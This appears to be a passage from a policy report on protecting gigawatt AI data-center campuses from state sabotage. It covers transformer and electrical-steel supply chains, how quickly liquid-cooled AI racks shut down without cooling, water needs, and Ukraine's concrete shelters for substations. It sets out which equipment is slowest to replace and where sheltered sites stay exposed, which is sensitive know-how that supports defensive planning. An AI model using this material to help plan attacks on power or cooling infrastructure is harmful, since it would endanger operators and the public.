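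Moving an order to the front of one factory's queue may not get the transformer built quickly. Bushings, the insulated posts that carry current through the wall of the tank, have lead times of two years, according to Patel (2026), in *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion*. If the factory had none to spare, a priority order would still take about two years unless the government also gave it priority with the parts makers or took bushings meant for another customer.

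The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept certain orders for national defense and fill them first. But American factories met only 20% of the country's demand for large power transformers in 2025, RMI reports. To get priority for a unit made in South Korea or Mexico, the US government would have to ask the foreign government for help or pay the manufacturer and its other customers.

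A much faster option is to take a transformer almost finished for another customer. If its voltages and size happened to suit the campus, it could arrive in weeks or months. Refurbishing an old unit may also be faster than building one, and ESS News reports that some developers already do this while they wait for new equipment.

None of the substation failures in the previous section tested how fast a factory could build an emergency replacement. The closest example from an AI campus is Abilene, where the builders planned to rely partly on temporary transformers for about seven months. They wanted to open sooner and, unlike an owner whose transformer has just failed, had time to prepare. Their plan suggests that a gigawatt-scale substation can run partly on temporary units for months if its owner can find them. Programs that keep spare transformers try to make such units available.

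### Electrical steel and the reluctance to expand

Transformer makers hesitated to build more factories despite high prices and full order books, because many had expanded during the housing boom of 2004 to 2007 and lost heavily when it ended. According to the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, they stayed cautious even after it became clear that the latest surge in demand was more than an ordinary cycle. European utilities reassured them by committing to purchases for five to ten years, which reserved much of the available capacity. American utilities rarely sign such long contracts, partly because state regulators may object to money tied up in inventory.

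Factories that do expand need more electrical steel. *Public Factories for Critical Energy Components* (Dodge, 2026) reports that Cleveland-Cliffs is the only American company that makes the grain-oriented kind, and that it cannot meet domestic transformer makers' needs. Another steelmaker, ATI, closed its production line in 2016 because it was losing money. Dodge explains that steel companies have preferred to make a different electrical steel for cars, which earns more. American transformer makers therefore import about 80% of their electrical steel, mainly from Mexico, Canada, South Korea and China. Tariffs on steel and copper raise the cost of those imports, even though the government wants more transformers made at home.

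### Dependence on imports, and the comparison with China

Wood Mackenzie estimates that about 80% of the large power transformers that American buyers install come from abroad. Several publications repeat this number, but *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs* (Behr, 2025) and the Climate Leadership Council both took it from Wood Mackenzie, so they don't independently confirm it. Most imported transformers come from friendly countries. Mexico supplied 34% of the value of all American transformer imports, large and small, in the year to July 2026, according to the Climate Leadership Council.

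Transformer factories in friendly countries may still depend on Chinese steel and parts. The Climate Leadership Council compares this with dependence on rare-earth magnets. When China restricted magnet exports in 2025, shipments to the United States fell sharply, and some American production lines suffered. China could also restrict exports of transformer materials, and it would have the most reason to do so during a crisis in which it might also attack a data center. The data center would then need new transformers just as they became harder to make.

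The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* says that China makes over 70% of the world's transformer steel. It gives no source for the figure, which may be too high, but China certainly produces much more than the United States. It also says that only two American plants can build the large transformers that important data centers need. Wood Mackenzie's average lead times describe the American market, so Chinese lead times are harder to establish. They are probably shorter, because a Chinese buyer has more domestic factories to choose from, and a government that owns the main grid companies can more easily redirect a transformer from one project to another.

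If so, damage to the same equipment would delay an American project longer than a Chinese one. The theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction assumes that each side can stop the other's project. A side that can replace its transformers in half the time has less to fear from sabotage and might be more willing to risk it.

Imported transformers may also pose a security risk. The steel, copper and oil are passive, and acceptance tests should catch most crude defects. But modern units also have electronic monitors and controls, and a hostile supplier could in principle tamper with those in ways that are harder to find. A buyer can have an independent laboratory inspect the electronics or install its own, though this adds some delay. It can also refuse Chinese-made units, which leaves fewer factories that could supply a replacement in an emergency. Existing American rules discourage Chinese content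 in energy projects that receive federal incentives, but POWER's account suggests that they work through tax credits. A private AI campus that claims no such credit could still buy a Chinese transformer if no other law prevented it.

### New factories and government measures

Manufacturers have started to build in the United States despite their earlier caution. The table lists the largest projects, with dates and costs from POWER and ESS News. Details of the Mississippi plant are from Walton (2026), *Hitachi to double US production of small and medium-sized power transformers*, and Kowalski (2026), *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029*.

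| Factory | Product | Investment | Planned start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens Energy, Charlotte, North Carolina | Large power transformers | $421 million | Early 2027 |
| Eaton, South Carolina | Three-phase transformers | $340 million | 2027 |
| Hitachi Energy, South Boston, Virginia | Large power transformers | $457 million | 2028 |
| Hitachi Energy, Gallman, Mississippi | 10 to 160 MVA, up to 230 kV | $528 million | 2029 |

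Hitachi Energy is also spending 270 million Canadian dollars on a plant in Quebec, where it aims to nearly triple its output of large transformers. The plants in Charlotte, South Boston and Quebec matter most for a gigawatt campus. The Mississippi plant will not make transformers as large as the example's 300 MVA, 345 kV units, but it could free capacity at factories that do by taking some of their smaller orders. New plants also take years to reach full production, and they will compete for the same steel, bushings and skilled winders.

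RMI reports that in January 2026 Congress gave the Department of Energy $375 million to strengthen the supply of transformers and other grid equipment. In April President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act in the *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (Federal Register, 2026), which calls the country's capacity to make and install such equipment "dangerously limited". Section 303 lets the government buy equipment, promise future purchases and help finance factories, while a separate power lets it move urgent orders to the front of a queue. The Department of Energy had not yet named any projects or funding when the determination came out, according to ENR's *Trump Taps Defense Production Act to Address Grid Equipment, Energy Project Bottlenecks*.

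The $375 million is less than the cost of the Charlotte factory alone. A promise to buy surplus transformers might achieve more for the same money, because manufacturers fear another collapse in demand. The government would pay only if orders fell, and it would keep the transformers it bought as a reserve.

RMI expects shortages of grid equipment to last until at least 2030. *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) describes a Johns Hopkins study by Dvorkin and Boyu Yao, which estimates that the United States will be almost 15% short of transformers over the next four years if demand stays high. A trade disruption that cut off up to 70% of materials from unstable partners would widen the gap to about 25%. Data centers could account for up to two-thirds of the expected equipment shortfall. The study finds that there would be enough transformers if demand grew only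 modestly, and waits might then fall back toward the 50 weeks of 2021.

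## How fast does a data center fail without cooling, and how much water does it need?

A rack of liquid-cooled AI chips can run for between a few seconds and about a minute after its coolant stops flowing. If only the outdoor cooling equipment stops and the pumps keep running, the water already in the pipes keeps the chips going for several more minutes. The chips then switch themselves off, usually before they are damaged, so the length of the outage depends on how fast the owner can restore the cooling. Restoring it took between ten hours and about a day after recent accidents, but replacing outdoor equipment destroyed in an attack would take months. Campuses that cool by evaporation also depend on a water supply, and they need about 36,000 cubic meters a day to remove a gigawatt of heat.

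### The first minutes

Air-cooled rooms heat up more slowly than liquid-cooled racks, mainly because their racks use less power. Suppose a room of 400 square meters, 5 meters high, holds 100 conventional racks of 10 kilowatts each. If the air absorbed all the heat, it would warm by 10 °C in about 25 seconds. But the racks weigh perhaps 80 tonnes, and if all that metal warmed evenly with the air, the same rise would take about seven minutes. The real time is somewhere in between. Guidelines from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, recommend that air enter the servers below 27 °C, according to *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026). Keeping the room cooler than that gives the operator a little more time.

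An AI rack draws about ten times as much power in a similar space. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) models a 25-kilogram computing unit that draws 5 kilowatts. The unit is meant for space, but it would heat up the same way on the ground. It absorbs 12,500 joules for each degree it warms, so without cooling its temperature rises by 0.4 °C per second and uses up a 25 °C safety margin in about a minute.

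Vertiv, which sells cooling and backup power equipment, says a high-power chip can reach its limit much sooner, in under a second. That figure is for the chip, which heats faster than the unit as a whole because it is light and its heat takes time to spread. A 1,000-watt chip attached to 200 grams of copper would warm by about 13 °C per second, so the same 25 °C margin would last about two seconds. Vertiv's figure is plausible for a chip that was already running close to its limit.

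In *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers*, Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia tested real servers of different types at various workloads and coolant temperatures, and found that a cooling failure can shut down a data center in less than a minute. The servers had ordinary processors, which use much less power than AI chips, so a current AI rack probably has less time.

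When a chip gets too hot, it first slows down, or throttles, which reduces the heat it produces. The Tesla V100, an older NVIDIA chip, starts to throttle at about 85 °C, according to *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters*. A throttled chip still produces some heat, so if the coolant isn't moving, the chip eventually reaches a second limit and switches off. Chips also throttle when the cooling works normally, so a slowdown doesn't always mean that the cooling is failing. *A Physics-Aware Framework for Short-Term GPU Power Forecasting of AI Data Centers* (2026) examined data from an MIT computing system and found that power dropped suddenly after long periods of heavy use, at temperatures well within the chips' limits.

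The pumps matter more than the chillers in these first minutes. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) calculates that the chilled-water loop of a data center with 100 MW of computing holds roughly 0.5 to 1.5 million liters. If the chillers stop but the pumps keep that water moving, 100 MW of heat warms it by 10 °C in 3 to 10 minutes. Pumps use far less electricity than chillers, so batteries can run them until the backup generators start.

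Vertiv reports that most liquid-cooled installations have no dedicated backup power for the cooling system, though it has a commercial interest in selling such equipment. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, warns that liquid cooling can shorten the ride-through on battery power and that one cooling failure can affect several servers. Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026) explains that redundant pumps or spare cooling units usually take over when something breaks. This works when a pump wears out, but not if all the pumps lose power together.

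It is less clear how well the rest of the hardware survives. Automatic shutdown protects the processor, but Vertiv notes that memory, power regulators and storage may lack equivalent protection and can keep heating up afterward. The trade publication DatacenterDynamics also mentions a risk of permanent damage. Whether the chips survive would matter a great deal to a rival state. If they do, the campus can resume work as soon as the cooling returns. Otherwise, it would have to spend billions of dollars on new ones.

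### Cooling failures at working data centers

CME Group runs one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges from a CyrusOne data center in Aurora, Illinois. At 9:41 p.m. Eastern time on November 27, 2025, CME told clients that it had halted its markets (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025). They stayed closed for more than 10 hours. CyrusOne had first warned its customers of a problem at 4:19 a.m. Central time that day, according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). Bloomberg puts the gap between the warning and the outage at about 12 hours, but CME's notice came more than 16 hours after the warning.

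The cooling system became overloaded because staff and contractors had not followed the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before a frost, according to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). CME says the first attempts at repair made things worse and eventually caused several chillers to fail. The site had electricity throughout. Like Heathrow, CME had paid for a backup that did not help. It chose not to switch to its backup data center in the New York area because the information it had suggested the outage would be short.

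An AWS failure in northern Virginia on May 7, 2026, affected many companies and appears in Haranas's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (2026). Coinbase's *A postmortem of our May 7, 2026 outage* (2026) reports that several chillers serving one data hall failed at the same time, and the racks shut down to prevent damage. AWS took nearly five hours to restore power to some of the equipment, according to AWS updates reproduced by Pingoru. It then waited for more cooling capacity before restarting the rest, as CRN's *AWS Confirms Data Center Outage Caused By ‘Thermal Event’* reports. The work took 26.5 hours in total, according to IsDown's *Increased Error Rate and Latency* (2026).

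When AWS closed the incident, a small number of virtual servers and storage volumes were still impaired, according to Couchbase's *Performance Degradation in AWS US-EAST-1 (AZ use1-az4)* (2026). AWS did not say in its updates whether heat had damaged any machines or why several chillers failed together. The chillers are unlikely to have broken down independently at the same moment, so they probably shared something that failed, such as a power feed, a pipe or a control system.

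Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, could not offer normal trading for about eight hours, even though AWS's other data centers in the region were working. It had put the computers that match buyers with sellers in a single building so that they could communicate quickly, and it had no automatic way to move their work elsewhere. AI developers also keep the chips for a training run close together to speed up communication.

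CoreWeave, a specialist AI company that rents out AI chips, also reported a cooling failure on November 20, 2026, and powered down some of its computers to reduce the heat, according to outages.live's *CoreWeave* (2026). Its first notice gave no cause or repair time. A separate power incident at the same location had lasted from October 22 to November 3.

Weather can affect every outdoor cooler on a site at once. Frost contributed to the CME outage. In *Британская больница Queen Alexandra объявила о критическом инциденте* (2026), the Russian trade site ServerNews reported that a chiller failed at a British hospital's data center during record heat in June 2026. A spare cooler is less useful in a heat wave because the other units are losing capacity too.

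Operators at CME and AWS restored cooling within about a day because most of the cooling plant was still there to repair and restart. If an attack destroyed the plant, recovery would take at least that long.

### The water that evaporates and the water that stays in the pipes

Evaporating a kilogram of warm water absorbs about 2.4 megajoules of heat. To remove 1 GW of heat, cooling towers must evaporate 1,000 ÷ 2.4 ≈ 417 kilograms of water every second, or 36,000 cubic meters a day. The average American home uses 522 liters a day indoors, according to Masanet, so the campus would evaporate as much water as about 69,000 homes use indoors.

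The towers need more water than this because evaporation leaves minerals behind, so operators regularly drain some of the remaining water and replace it. If they drain one liter for every three that evaporate, the campus needs 48,000 cubic meters a day. Actual use is lower in cold weather, when a tower removes more of the heat by warming the air. According to the Modern War Institute, some larger data centers consume up to 5 million gallons a day, or about 19,000 cubic meters. Evaporating that much water removes about 525 MW of heat, so the estimate for a full gigawatt is in a realistic range.

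The term "closed-loop" causes a lot of confusion about data centers. A closed loop recirculates the same water through sealed pipes. Builders fill it once, and operators occasionally flush and refill it. But a closed loop inside the building can pass its heat to an open cooling tower outside, which evaporates different water all day. Some outdoor equipment with closed pipes also uses water, spraying it on the pipes or into the incoming air. Masanet therefore warns analysts not to assume that closed-loop means no water use.

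People can also make the opposite mistake of counting the one-time first fill as regular consumption. For 100 MW of computing, Masanet estimates that the fill takes about as much water as three to eight American homes use indoors in a year. The example campus has 800 MW of computing, so its fill would take about 4,000 to 12,000 cubic meters. Evaporative towers for the full gigawatt would use that much every three to eight hours.

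A campus that evaporates no water may still depend on it indirectly, because many power plants use water for cooling. A drought could therefore reduce the campus's electricity supply. The published figures that Masanet compares, which exclude hydroelectric dams, range from zero to almost 5 liters consumed per kilowatt-hour. At 1 liter per kilowatt-hour, the plants supplying a 1 GW campus would consume 24,000 cubic meters a day.

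### Which designs need no water main?

The table compares the main ways to remove heat from the example campus. The electricity figures assume that chillers handle all 800 MW of heat from the computers. On a hot day, an air-cooled chiller typically moves about four units of heat for each unit of electricity, and a chiller connected to a cooling tower moves about six.

| System | Continuous water use | Electricity | Outdoor space | What remains outdoors |
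|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling towers alone | 36,000 m³ a day, plus drainage | Low: fans and pumps | Small | Towers and water supply |
| Chillers with cooling towers | Slightly more | About 130 MW for the chillers | Small | Towers and water supply |
| Air-cooled chillers | Almost none | About 200 MW | Large | Hundreds of chillers |
| Dry coolers | Almost none | Low to moderate: fans and pumps | Largest | Hundreds of coolers |
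| Dry coolers with water sprays | Some, on hot days | Low to moderate | Large | Coolers, and a water supply for hot days |
| River or seawater, used once | About 24 m³ a second, all returned | Low: pumps | Small | Intake and outlet |

A dry cooler works like a car radiator. Fans blow outside air across pipes full of warm liquid, and nothing evaporates. Dry coolers need a lot of space because air carries little heat. Removing 1 GW with air that warms by 10 °C takes about 85,000 cubic meters of air per second. A cooling tower needs roughly a fifth as much air, since the water vapor carries most of the heat. At a typical air speed of 2.5 meters per second, the dry coolers' heat-exchange surfaces would need a total area of about 3.4 hectares facing the airflow. Manufacturers arrange these surfaces in a V shape to save ground, but the rows of coolers need gaps between them, so the equipment would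 still occupy a few hectares.

Dry cooling used to require chillers for much of the year, because chips needed colder liquid than the outside air could provide. Newer AI chips tolerate much warmer liquid. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* says its Rubin chips run at full performance with coolant entering the rack at 45 °C. Masanet estimates that a dry cooler can deliver liquid at that temperature when the outside air is 40 °C or cooler.

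*AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026) calculates that with coolant entering the racks at 45 °C, dry coolers could cool such a system without chillers for 99.5% of the year across 77.2% of the world's land. To do this everywhere, dry coolers would need the coolant to enter at 49 °C, while evaporative systems would need only 33 °C. During the other 44 hours or so each year, the owner could run a few chillers, spray water on the coolers or slow down some of the chips.

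This only works if every part of the computer can tolerate the heat. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) points out that warmer water requires chips and cold plates rated for it. Masanet notes that many racks use liquid cooling for the processors and air cooling for everything else, and the air-cooled parts usually need coolant colder than 45 °C. A real campus would probably keep some chillers for them.

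Air-cooled chillers, which Abilene already uses, and dry coolers both remove the need for a water main. Dry coolers with warm liquid seem the better choice for an owner worried about sabotage, because backup power has to run only fans and pumps instead of 200 MW of compressors. Both designs leave hundreds of machines in the open air. Losing one machine has little effect, which is an advantage over four large transformers, but the machines cover too much ground to enclose cheaply.

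### How much protection a tank of water provides

Chillers often need several minutes to restart after losing power. Owners can store chilled water in a tank to absorb heat during that time. Cooling a 1 GW load for ten minutes means absorbing 600 gigajoules of heat. If the water warms by 10 °C, this takes about 14,000 cubic meters, enough to fill a tank 15 meters high and 35 meters across. A campus that normally uses 45 °C coolant could need only a third as much water if it kept the tank cold enough for the water to warm by 30 °C.

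Chilled water can't replace the outdoor plant for long. A full day would take about 2 million cubic meters at the same 10-degree rise.

Stored water lasts much longer if the campus has working cooling towers and has lost only its water main. Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs 57 times as much heat as warming it by 10 °C. The same 14,000 cubic meters would replace what the towers evaporate for more than nine hours. A week's supply would be 252,000 cubic meters, not counting drainage, which is enough to fill a pond 5 meters deep covering 5 hectares. A rural campus may have that much land. Masanet notes that some data centers already use storage tanks to reduce their peak demand on the local water system, and the same tanks could serve in an emergency.

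### How quickly could an owner replace the cooling plant?

Brookings's *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists cooling systems with transformers and generators as components whose loss can take large computing clusters offline. Cooling equipment should be quicker to replace, but there is less evidence for this. There seems to be no public survey of chiller lead times comparable to Wood Mackenzie's figures for transformers, so the estimates here are based on how the equipment is built and used.

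Several companies make standard models of chillers and dry coolers that a truck can carry. If each unit removes 2 MW of heat, the example campus needs about 500. Losing 50 would cut its cooling by a tenth, and it could rent chillers while it waited for new ones. CyrusOne used additional equipment to restore cooling during the CME outage. Large cooling towers take more work to replace because crews assemble them on site.

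A campus can withstand more damage to its coolers in cool weather than in hot weather. Suppose its dry coolers receive liquid at 55 °C and can handle the full load when the air is 40 °C, a difference of 15 °C. When the air is 20 °C, the difference is 35 °C, and each cooler can remove about twice as much heat if the pumps can send it enough liquid. The campus could then lose about half of its coolers and keep every chip running. In a heat wave, it would have to shut down computers in proportion to the coolers it had lost.

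Replacing all 500 units would be much harder, because no rental company is likely to have a gigawatt of cooling in stock. If manufacturers could divert 20 units a week from other customers, the deliveries would take 25 weeks, and crews would also need time to repair the pipes, wiring and foundations. The whole job would probably take six months to a year, with some computing back within weeks. By comparison, a large transformer would take 13 to 15 months, even if the order went to the front of the queue.

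## Can substations, transformers and cooling plant be shielded where they stand?

An owner can shield large transformers against gunfire and drones for a small fraction of what the campus costs. Ukraine has put dozens of them inside concrete shelters since 2023, and by October 2025 Russia had destroyed only one inside a finished shelter. Such shelters can't reliably stop a heavy missile, and the nearby switchgear and coolers cover too much ground to enclose the same way.

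| Threat | What can stop it | What gets past |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders | Fences, cameras, guards | Anyone with permission to enter |
| Gunfire | Walls that stop bullets and block the view | Anything that comes from above |
| Small drones | Nets, roofs, jamming | Larger drones, and drones that need no radio link |
| Large attack drones | Concrete shelters, air defense | Hits on equipment outside the shelters |
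| Cruise and ballistic missiles | Air defense, some of the time | Part of any large salvo |

### Fences, walls and nets

A fence slows intruders, and cameras and motion sensors help guards locate them, but these measures don't protect against employees and contractors. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a study of threats to AI data centers by the American Security Project, a policy group, cites industry surveys that found breaches by insiders to be five times as frequent as breaches by outsiders. No federal rule requires background checks for people who work at these sites.

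Chain-link fences don't stop bullets, so after the Metcalf attack some American utilities built solid walls around important substations. The walls are concrete or steel panels, thick enough to stop rifle fire and tall enough to hide the transformers. They have to stand far enough from the transformers for air to reach the radiators.

Large transformers are full of oil, and fire barriers help keep a burning one from igniting the next. American fire-protection guidance commonly calls for a gap of about 15 meters between large units, or a wall that resists fire for two hours. Wider spacing also makes it less likely that one explosion will damage two transformers. It requires more land and some extra cable, which a new rural campus can easily afford. But spacing doesn't help if an attacker aims at each transformer separately.

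Small drones carry a few kilograms. A steel net a few meters from the equipment can catch one, or make it explode far enough away to do less harm. Nets are cheap and let air through, so they suit coolers as well as transformers. They are weak against larger drones. Serhii Sukhomlyn, who then headed Ukraine's State Agency for Restoration and Infrastructure Development (the Restoration Agency), told 112.ua that large drones had damaged the net at one substation but not the concrete behind it.

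Jamming breaks the radio link between a drone and its pilot or disrupts the drone's satellite navigation. Ukrenergo, which runs Ukraine's high-voltage grid, spent 409 million hryvnias (about $10 million) on jamming equipment in 2024, and by the end of that year it had fully equipped 10 of its 22 priority sites. Jamming has little effect on a drone that steers itself by camera.

### Ukraine's concrete shelters

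Russia began striking Ukraine's high-voltage substations on a large scale in October 2022 and caused the only nationwide blackout in the country's history. The government asked the military's General Staff and the emergency service to design standard protective structures. In the summer of 2023 it assigned the work at 22 substations to the Restoration Agency and at 63 to Ukrenergo. *How much Ukraine spends on protecting its energy system* (2025), an investigation by the news site Censor.net, describes the three planned levels of protection and draws on a parliamentary commission's count of what was built. Dollar figures below use a rate of 42 hryvnias to the dollar, roughly the 2025 average.

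| Protection | What it should withstand | Approximate cost | Progress by October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbags and gabions, which are wire cages full of stone or sand (Level I) | Flying fragments | Not published | Standard at priority sites |
| Concrete shelter (Level II) | Attack drones and missile fragments | $3 million to $10 million per transformer | 69 transformers connected, 5 being connected, 45 shelters under construction |
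| Missile-resistant hall (Level III) | Direct hits by individual missiles | $106 million per substation | None of 22 finished |

A large substation can cover dozens of hectares, so planners in Ukraine reserved concrete for the equipment that takes longest to replace, mostly autotransformers. These are large power transformers in which the high-voltage and low-voltage circuits share part of one coil.

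Oleksandr Kharchenko, who directs a Ukrainian energy research center, put the shelters' effectiveness at 98% in Media Center Ukraine's *Second-level power grid protection in Ukraine shows 98% effectiveness* (2025). By October 15, 2025, Ukraine had lost one of 74 protected transformers, to a direct hit from a heavy missile. That total matches the commission's count of 69 transformers in service plus the five that crews were still connecting. The 98% is the share of transformers that survived, including any that Russia never hit, so it doesn't measure how often a shelter stops a drone.

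Reports of individual attacks are better evidence. Kharchenko describes a site that took 13 hits in one attack and kept working. Sukhomlyn said in NV's *Ukraine secures dozens of power substations, plans protection for 120 more* (2026) that his agency's shelters had taken up to 12 direct drone hits in a day without losing a transformer. However, the parliamentary commission lists one of the agency's 25 sheltered transformers as destroyed. The agency's newsletter, SARDI (2026), reports that a substation in the Sumy region kept running after 60 drone strikes.

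Some of these numbers may include drones that Russia launched at a site but that never hit the concrete. Energy minister Denys Shmyhal said in RBC-Ukraine's *Concrete sarcophagi protect transformers even after 20 Shahed hits* (2026) that some shelters had survived up to 20 hits by Shaheds, the Iranian-designed drones that Russia uses most. Sukhomlyn told 112.ua that Russia sent up to 20 drones a day at one substation and that five or six reached it. Five or six a day is still a severe test, but all these officials had a reason to present the program as a success.

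As a rough comparison, Russia destroyed several transformers in the second half of 2024 at sites where builders had not finished the concrete, according to the parliamentary commission. Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, then head of Ukrenergo, made a weaker claim for the company's protection before most of the shelters existed. He said in Ukrinform's *Ukrenergo saves half of its substation equipment through passive protection* that the protection had saved at least half of the objects in one series of attacks. The shelters very probably work against drones of the size Russia was using.

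### What the shelters cost, and how long they took

Ukrenergo paid an average of about 120 million hryvnias ($2.9 million) per transformer. The Restoration Agency's budget report, *Результати оцінки ефективності бюджетної програми за 2024 рік* (2025), gives an average of 877 million hryvnias per substation, which works out at about $10 million for each of the agency's 46 shelters. The parliamentary commission concluded that Ukrenergo's prices were close to market level and the agency's were three to four times higher. The agency says the substations' owners changed the designs during the work, partly because Russia kept shelling the sites.

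Ukraine's state auditors also found inflated prices, but their audit led to corrections of only 27.5 million hryvnias in contract prices and 2.4 million in completed work (*Реалізація експериментального проекту із захисту критичної інфраструктури паливно-енергетичного сектору*, 2025). They found larger failures in planning, as nobody had worked out beforehand how many people or how much money and material the project would need. The agency received 29.97 billion hryvnias in 2023 and 2024 and used 18.71 billion, according to Pryamy's *Funds unused, protection incomplete*.

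Newer contracts are cheaper. In 2026 the government ordered protection for 250 substations, transformers and small power units for 24.32 billion hryvnias, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukraine has classified the prices for the protection of energy facilities* (2026). That averages $2.3 million each, but many of these items are much smaller than a 300 MVA transformer.

The agency's 46 shelters took two years to build. Workers left for the army, and air-raid alerts stopped work for hours at a time. Ukrenergo had to revise its designs as the General Staff learned more about Russian weapons, and it didn't agree on a full list of requirements with the emergency service until August 2024. Ukranews' *Over 50% of energy facilities have anti-drone protection installed* explains that crews also have to disconnect a transformer while they build around it, so they can work on only a few at a time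 without causing blackouts.

The government set a short deadline for shelters at smaller regional substations. Crews started in November 2025 and had until March to finish. In Kyiv, they began protecting 26 pieces of equipment in May 2026. By the summer, the shelters for the large transformers were only 14% to 19% complete, and the agency hoped to finish them by the end of November, according to Sereda in *Ukraine has not concluded any new agreements to protect its energy sector*.

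Dunina (2026), in *Мільярди освоїли, а захист не побудували*, reports that contractors in the region around Kyiv had received 750 million hryvnias in advances for 26 protective structures but had finished none by November, six weeks after the last deadline. Official reports put average completion at 55%, but the paperwork for finished work covered only 15% of the total price. The General Staff found that some designs did not account for drones. These figures come from Oleksii Kucherenko, an opposition member of the parliamentary commission.

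An American owner would avoid most of these delays, because the site would not be under attack and the crew could build the shelters before the substation goes into service. A large transformer takes about two and a half years to arrive, which is long enough to build its shelter first.

### How much of the Ukrainian grid has shelters?

Politicians and grid officials disagree about how far the program has got. Shmyhal told parliament in January 2026 that almost every substation had concrete protection. In another answer, reported in Ukrinform's *Second level of protection for energy facilities underway at over 210 sites*, he said Ukrenergo had completed 80% of its share of the work and the Restoration Agency 95% of its share. Serhii Nahorniak, a governing-party member of parliament's energy committee, has inspected substations and says in *Лише третина трансформаторів у саркофагах* (November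 2026) that only a third of the transformers are inside concrete.

The two figures differ because Nahorniak includes every large transformer at 84 substations, while Shmyhal counts only the items on the government's priority list. At two or three transformers per substation, Nahorniak's total would be about 170 to 250, and a third of that would be 56 to 84. Shmyhal's percentages also include credit for half-built shelters. Nahorniak's figure is close to what the commission counted in October 2025, so it may be out of date. *Ukraine starts burying power substations ahead of a fourth winter of strikes* (Aris, 2026) reports that Ukrenergo had covered more than half of its transformers by the end of 2025, at a cost of about $300 million. The true share is probably closer to half than to a third or nearly all.

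Ukraine can manage with only some of its transformers sheltered because its grid was built when the country used three times as much electricity. Kudrytskyi estimated in Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrenergo secures over one-third of transformers with concrete shelters, ensuring sufficient capacity* (2025) that the about 70 sheltered transformers could carry almost all of the country's consumption. Long power cuts followed anyway, partly because Russia also destroyed power plants and other grid equipment. An AI campus has no such spare capacity. The example campus can run at full load only with all four of its large transformers, so its owner would have to shelter every one.

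### The equipment outside the concrete

Russia has adapted to the shelters. Ivan Yuryk, a member of Ukrenergo's board, said in November 2026 that the autotransformers were fairly well protected and that Russian attacks now spread damage across the open switchgear (Zhuravlov, 2026, *Росія змінила тактику ударів по електропідстанціях*). Crews can often fix the damage from a missile or drone within two or three hours if no second strike follows. Damage across a whole yard takes much longer to repair because crews have to replace many breakers and measuring devices. Few companies make this equipment, and Ukrenergo has to wait for its orders.

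It is still much better to lose switchgear than transformers. *Шмигаль попередив про складну зиму* reports Shmyhal saying in August 2026 that, thanks to the protective structures, engineers could repair the damage from a ballistic missile in a week instead of months. That speed depends on spare parts. Ukrenergo has received more than a billion euros in foreign grants since 2022 and has invested mainly in its emergency stock. A campus owner with sheltered transformers but no spare breakers might wait many months for new breakers from the factory.

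Ukrenergo has also begun to put concrete around substations' control equipment, a design its chief executive calls "Level II-plus". Each addition leaves less for an attacker to damage, but most of a substation's yard is bare conductors that need open space around them.

### Missiles and air defense

Ukraine designed missile-resistant halls that are 20 to 24 meters high and cover more than 10,000 square meters each. In UNN's *Russia strikes the same targets with "Shaheds" up to 20 times*, Sukhomlyn described them as new substations inside many layers of concrete, next to existing substations.

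The parliamentary commission put the 22 contracts at 98.26 billion hryvnias ($2.3 billion), compared with the agency's earlier estimate of 67.6 billion. Foreign donors refused to pay for all of them before anyone had tested the design. In September 2024 the government decided to finish only one or two halls, according to UNN's *The construction of the third level of protection has begun* (2024). The agency reported in late 2025 that the halls were between 10% and 56% complete and it had suspended the work. It signed no new contracts for them in 2025 or the first half of 2026.

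Ukraine stopped building these halls because of the price, but the price might not deter an AI company. At $106 million per substation, including new electrical equipment, a hall would cost well under 1% of a campus worth tens of billions of dollars. The owner would have more reason to worry about how long the hall would take to build and how well it would withstand a missile. After two years of work, the most advanced hall in Ukraine was about half finished, and no completed one has been tested by a missile strike.

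Ukraine relies on air defense to protect targets it can't enclose, but keeping up with the number of missiles is difficult. On November 3, 2026, Russia attacked with 289 drones, 59 cruise missiles and 17 ballistic missiles, according to *Russia hits substation critical for nuclear power plant in biggest mass attack* (Culverwell, 2026). The private energy company DTEK had to halt generation at three power plants, and several regions lost electricity. Shmyhal has said that intercepting a ballistic missile takes two or three Patriot missiles at about $3 million each. Trying to stop all 17 would have used 34 to 51 interceptors and cost about $100 million to $150 million.

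Shmyhal argued for concrete shelters on the grounds that one costs less than a Patriot interceptor. This is true of Ukrenergo's shelters but not of the Restoration Agency's. The comparison also overstates the value of concrete, because a shelter isn't meant to survive a direct hit from the ballistic missiles that Patriots are fired at. Ukraine needs both, and the IEA, an intergovernmental energy agency, recommends combining air defense with nets, barriers and concrete. It reports that the combination has repelled some recent attacks.

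### Heat, clearance and access

A shelter around a transformer has to let heat escape. Each of the example campus's large transformers gives off about 1.4 MW of heat at full load. If the air warms by 10 °C as it passes through, the shelter needs about 120 cubic meters of air per second. At 2.5 meters per second, that flow needs an inlet of 48 square meters, about 7 meters on a side, and an outlet of similar size. Faster fans allow smaller openings, and overlapping concrete walls can let air in while blocking fragments. The owner can also put the radiators outside the shelter and pipe the oil to them. An attack might then destroy the radiators, but they are much easier to replace than the core and coils.

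A bare conductor at 345 kV also has to stay roughly 2 to 3 meters from any wall, or the current can jump through the air. The conductors pass through the shelter in large insulators or heavily insulated cables. All this makes the shelter much bigger than the transformer inside it.

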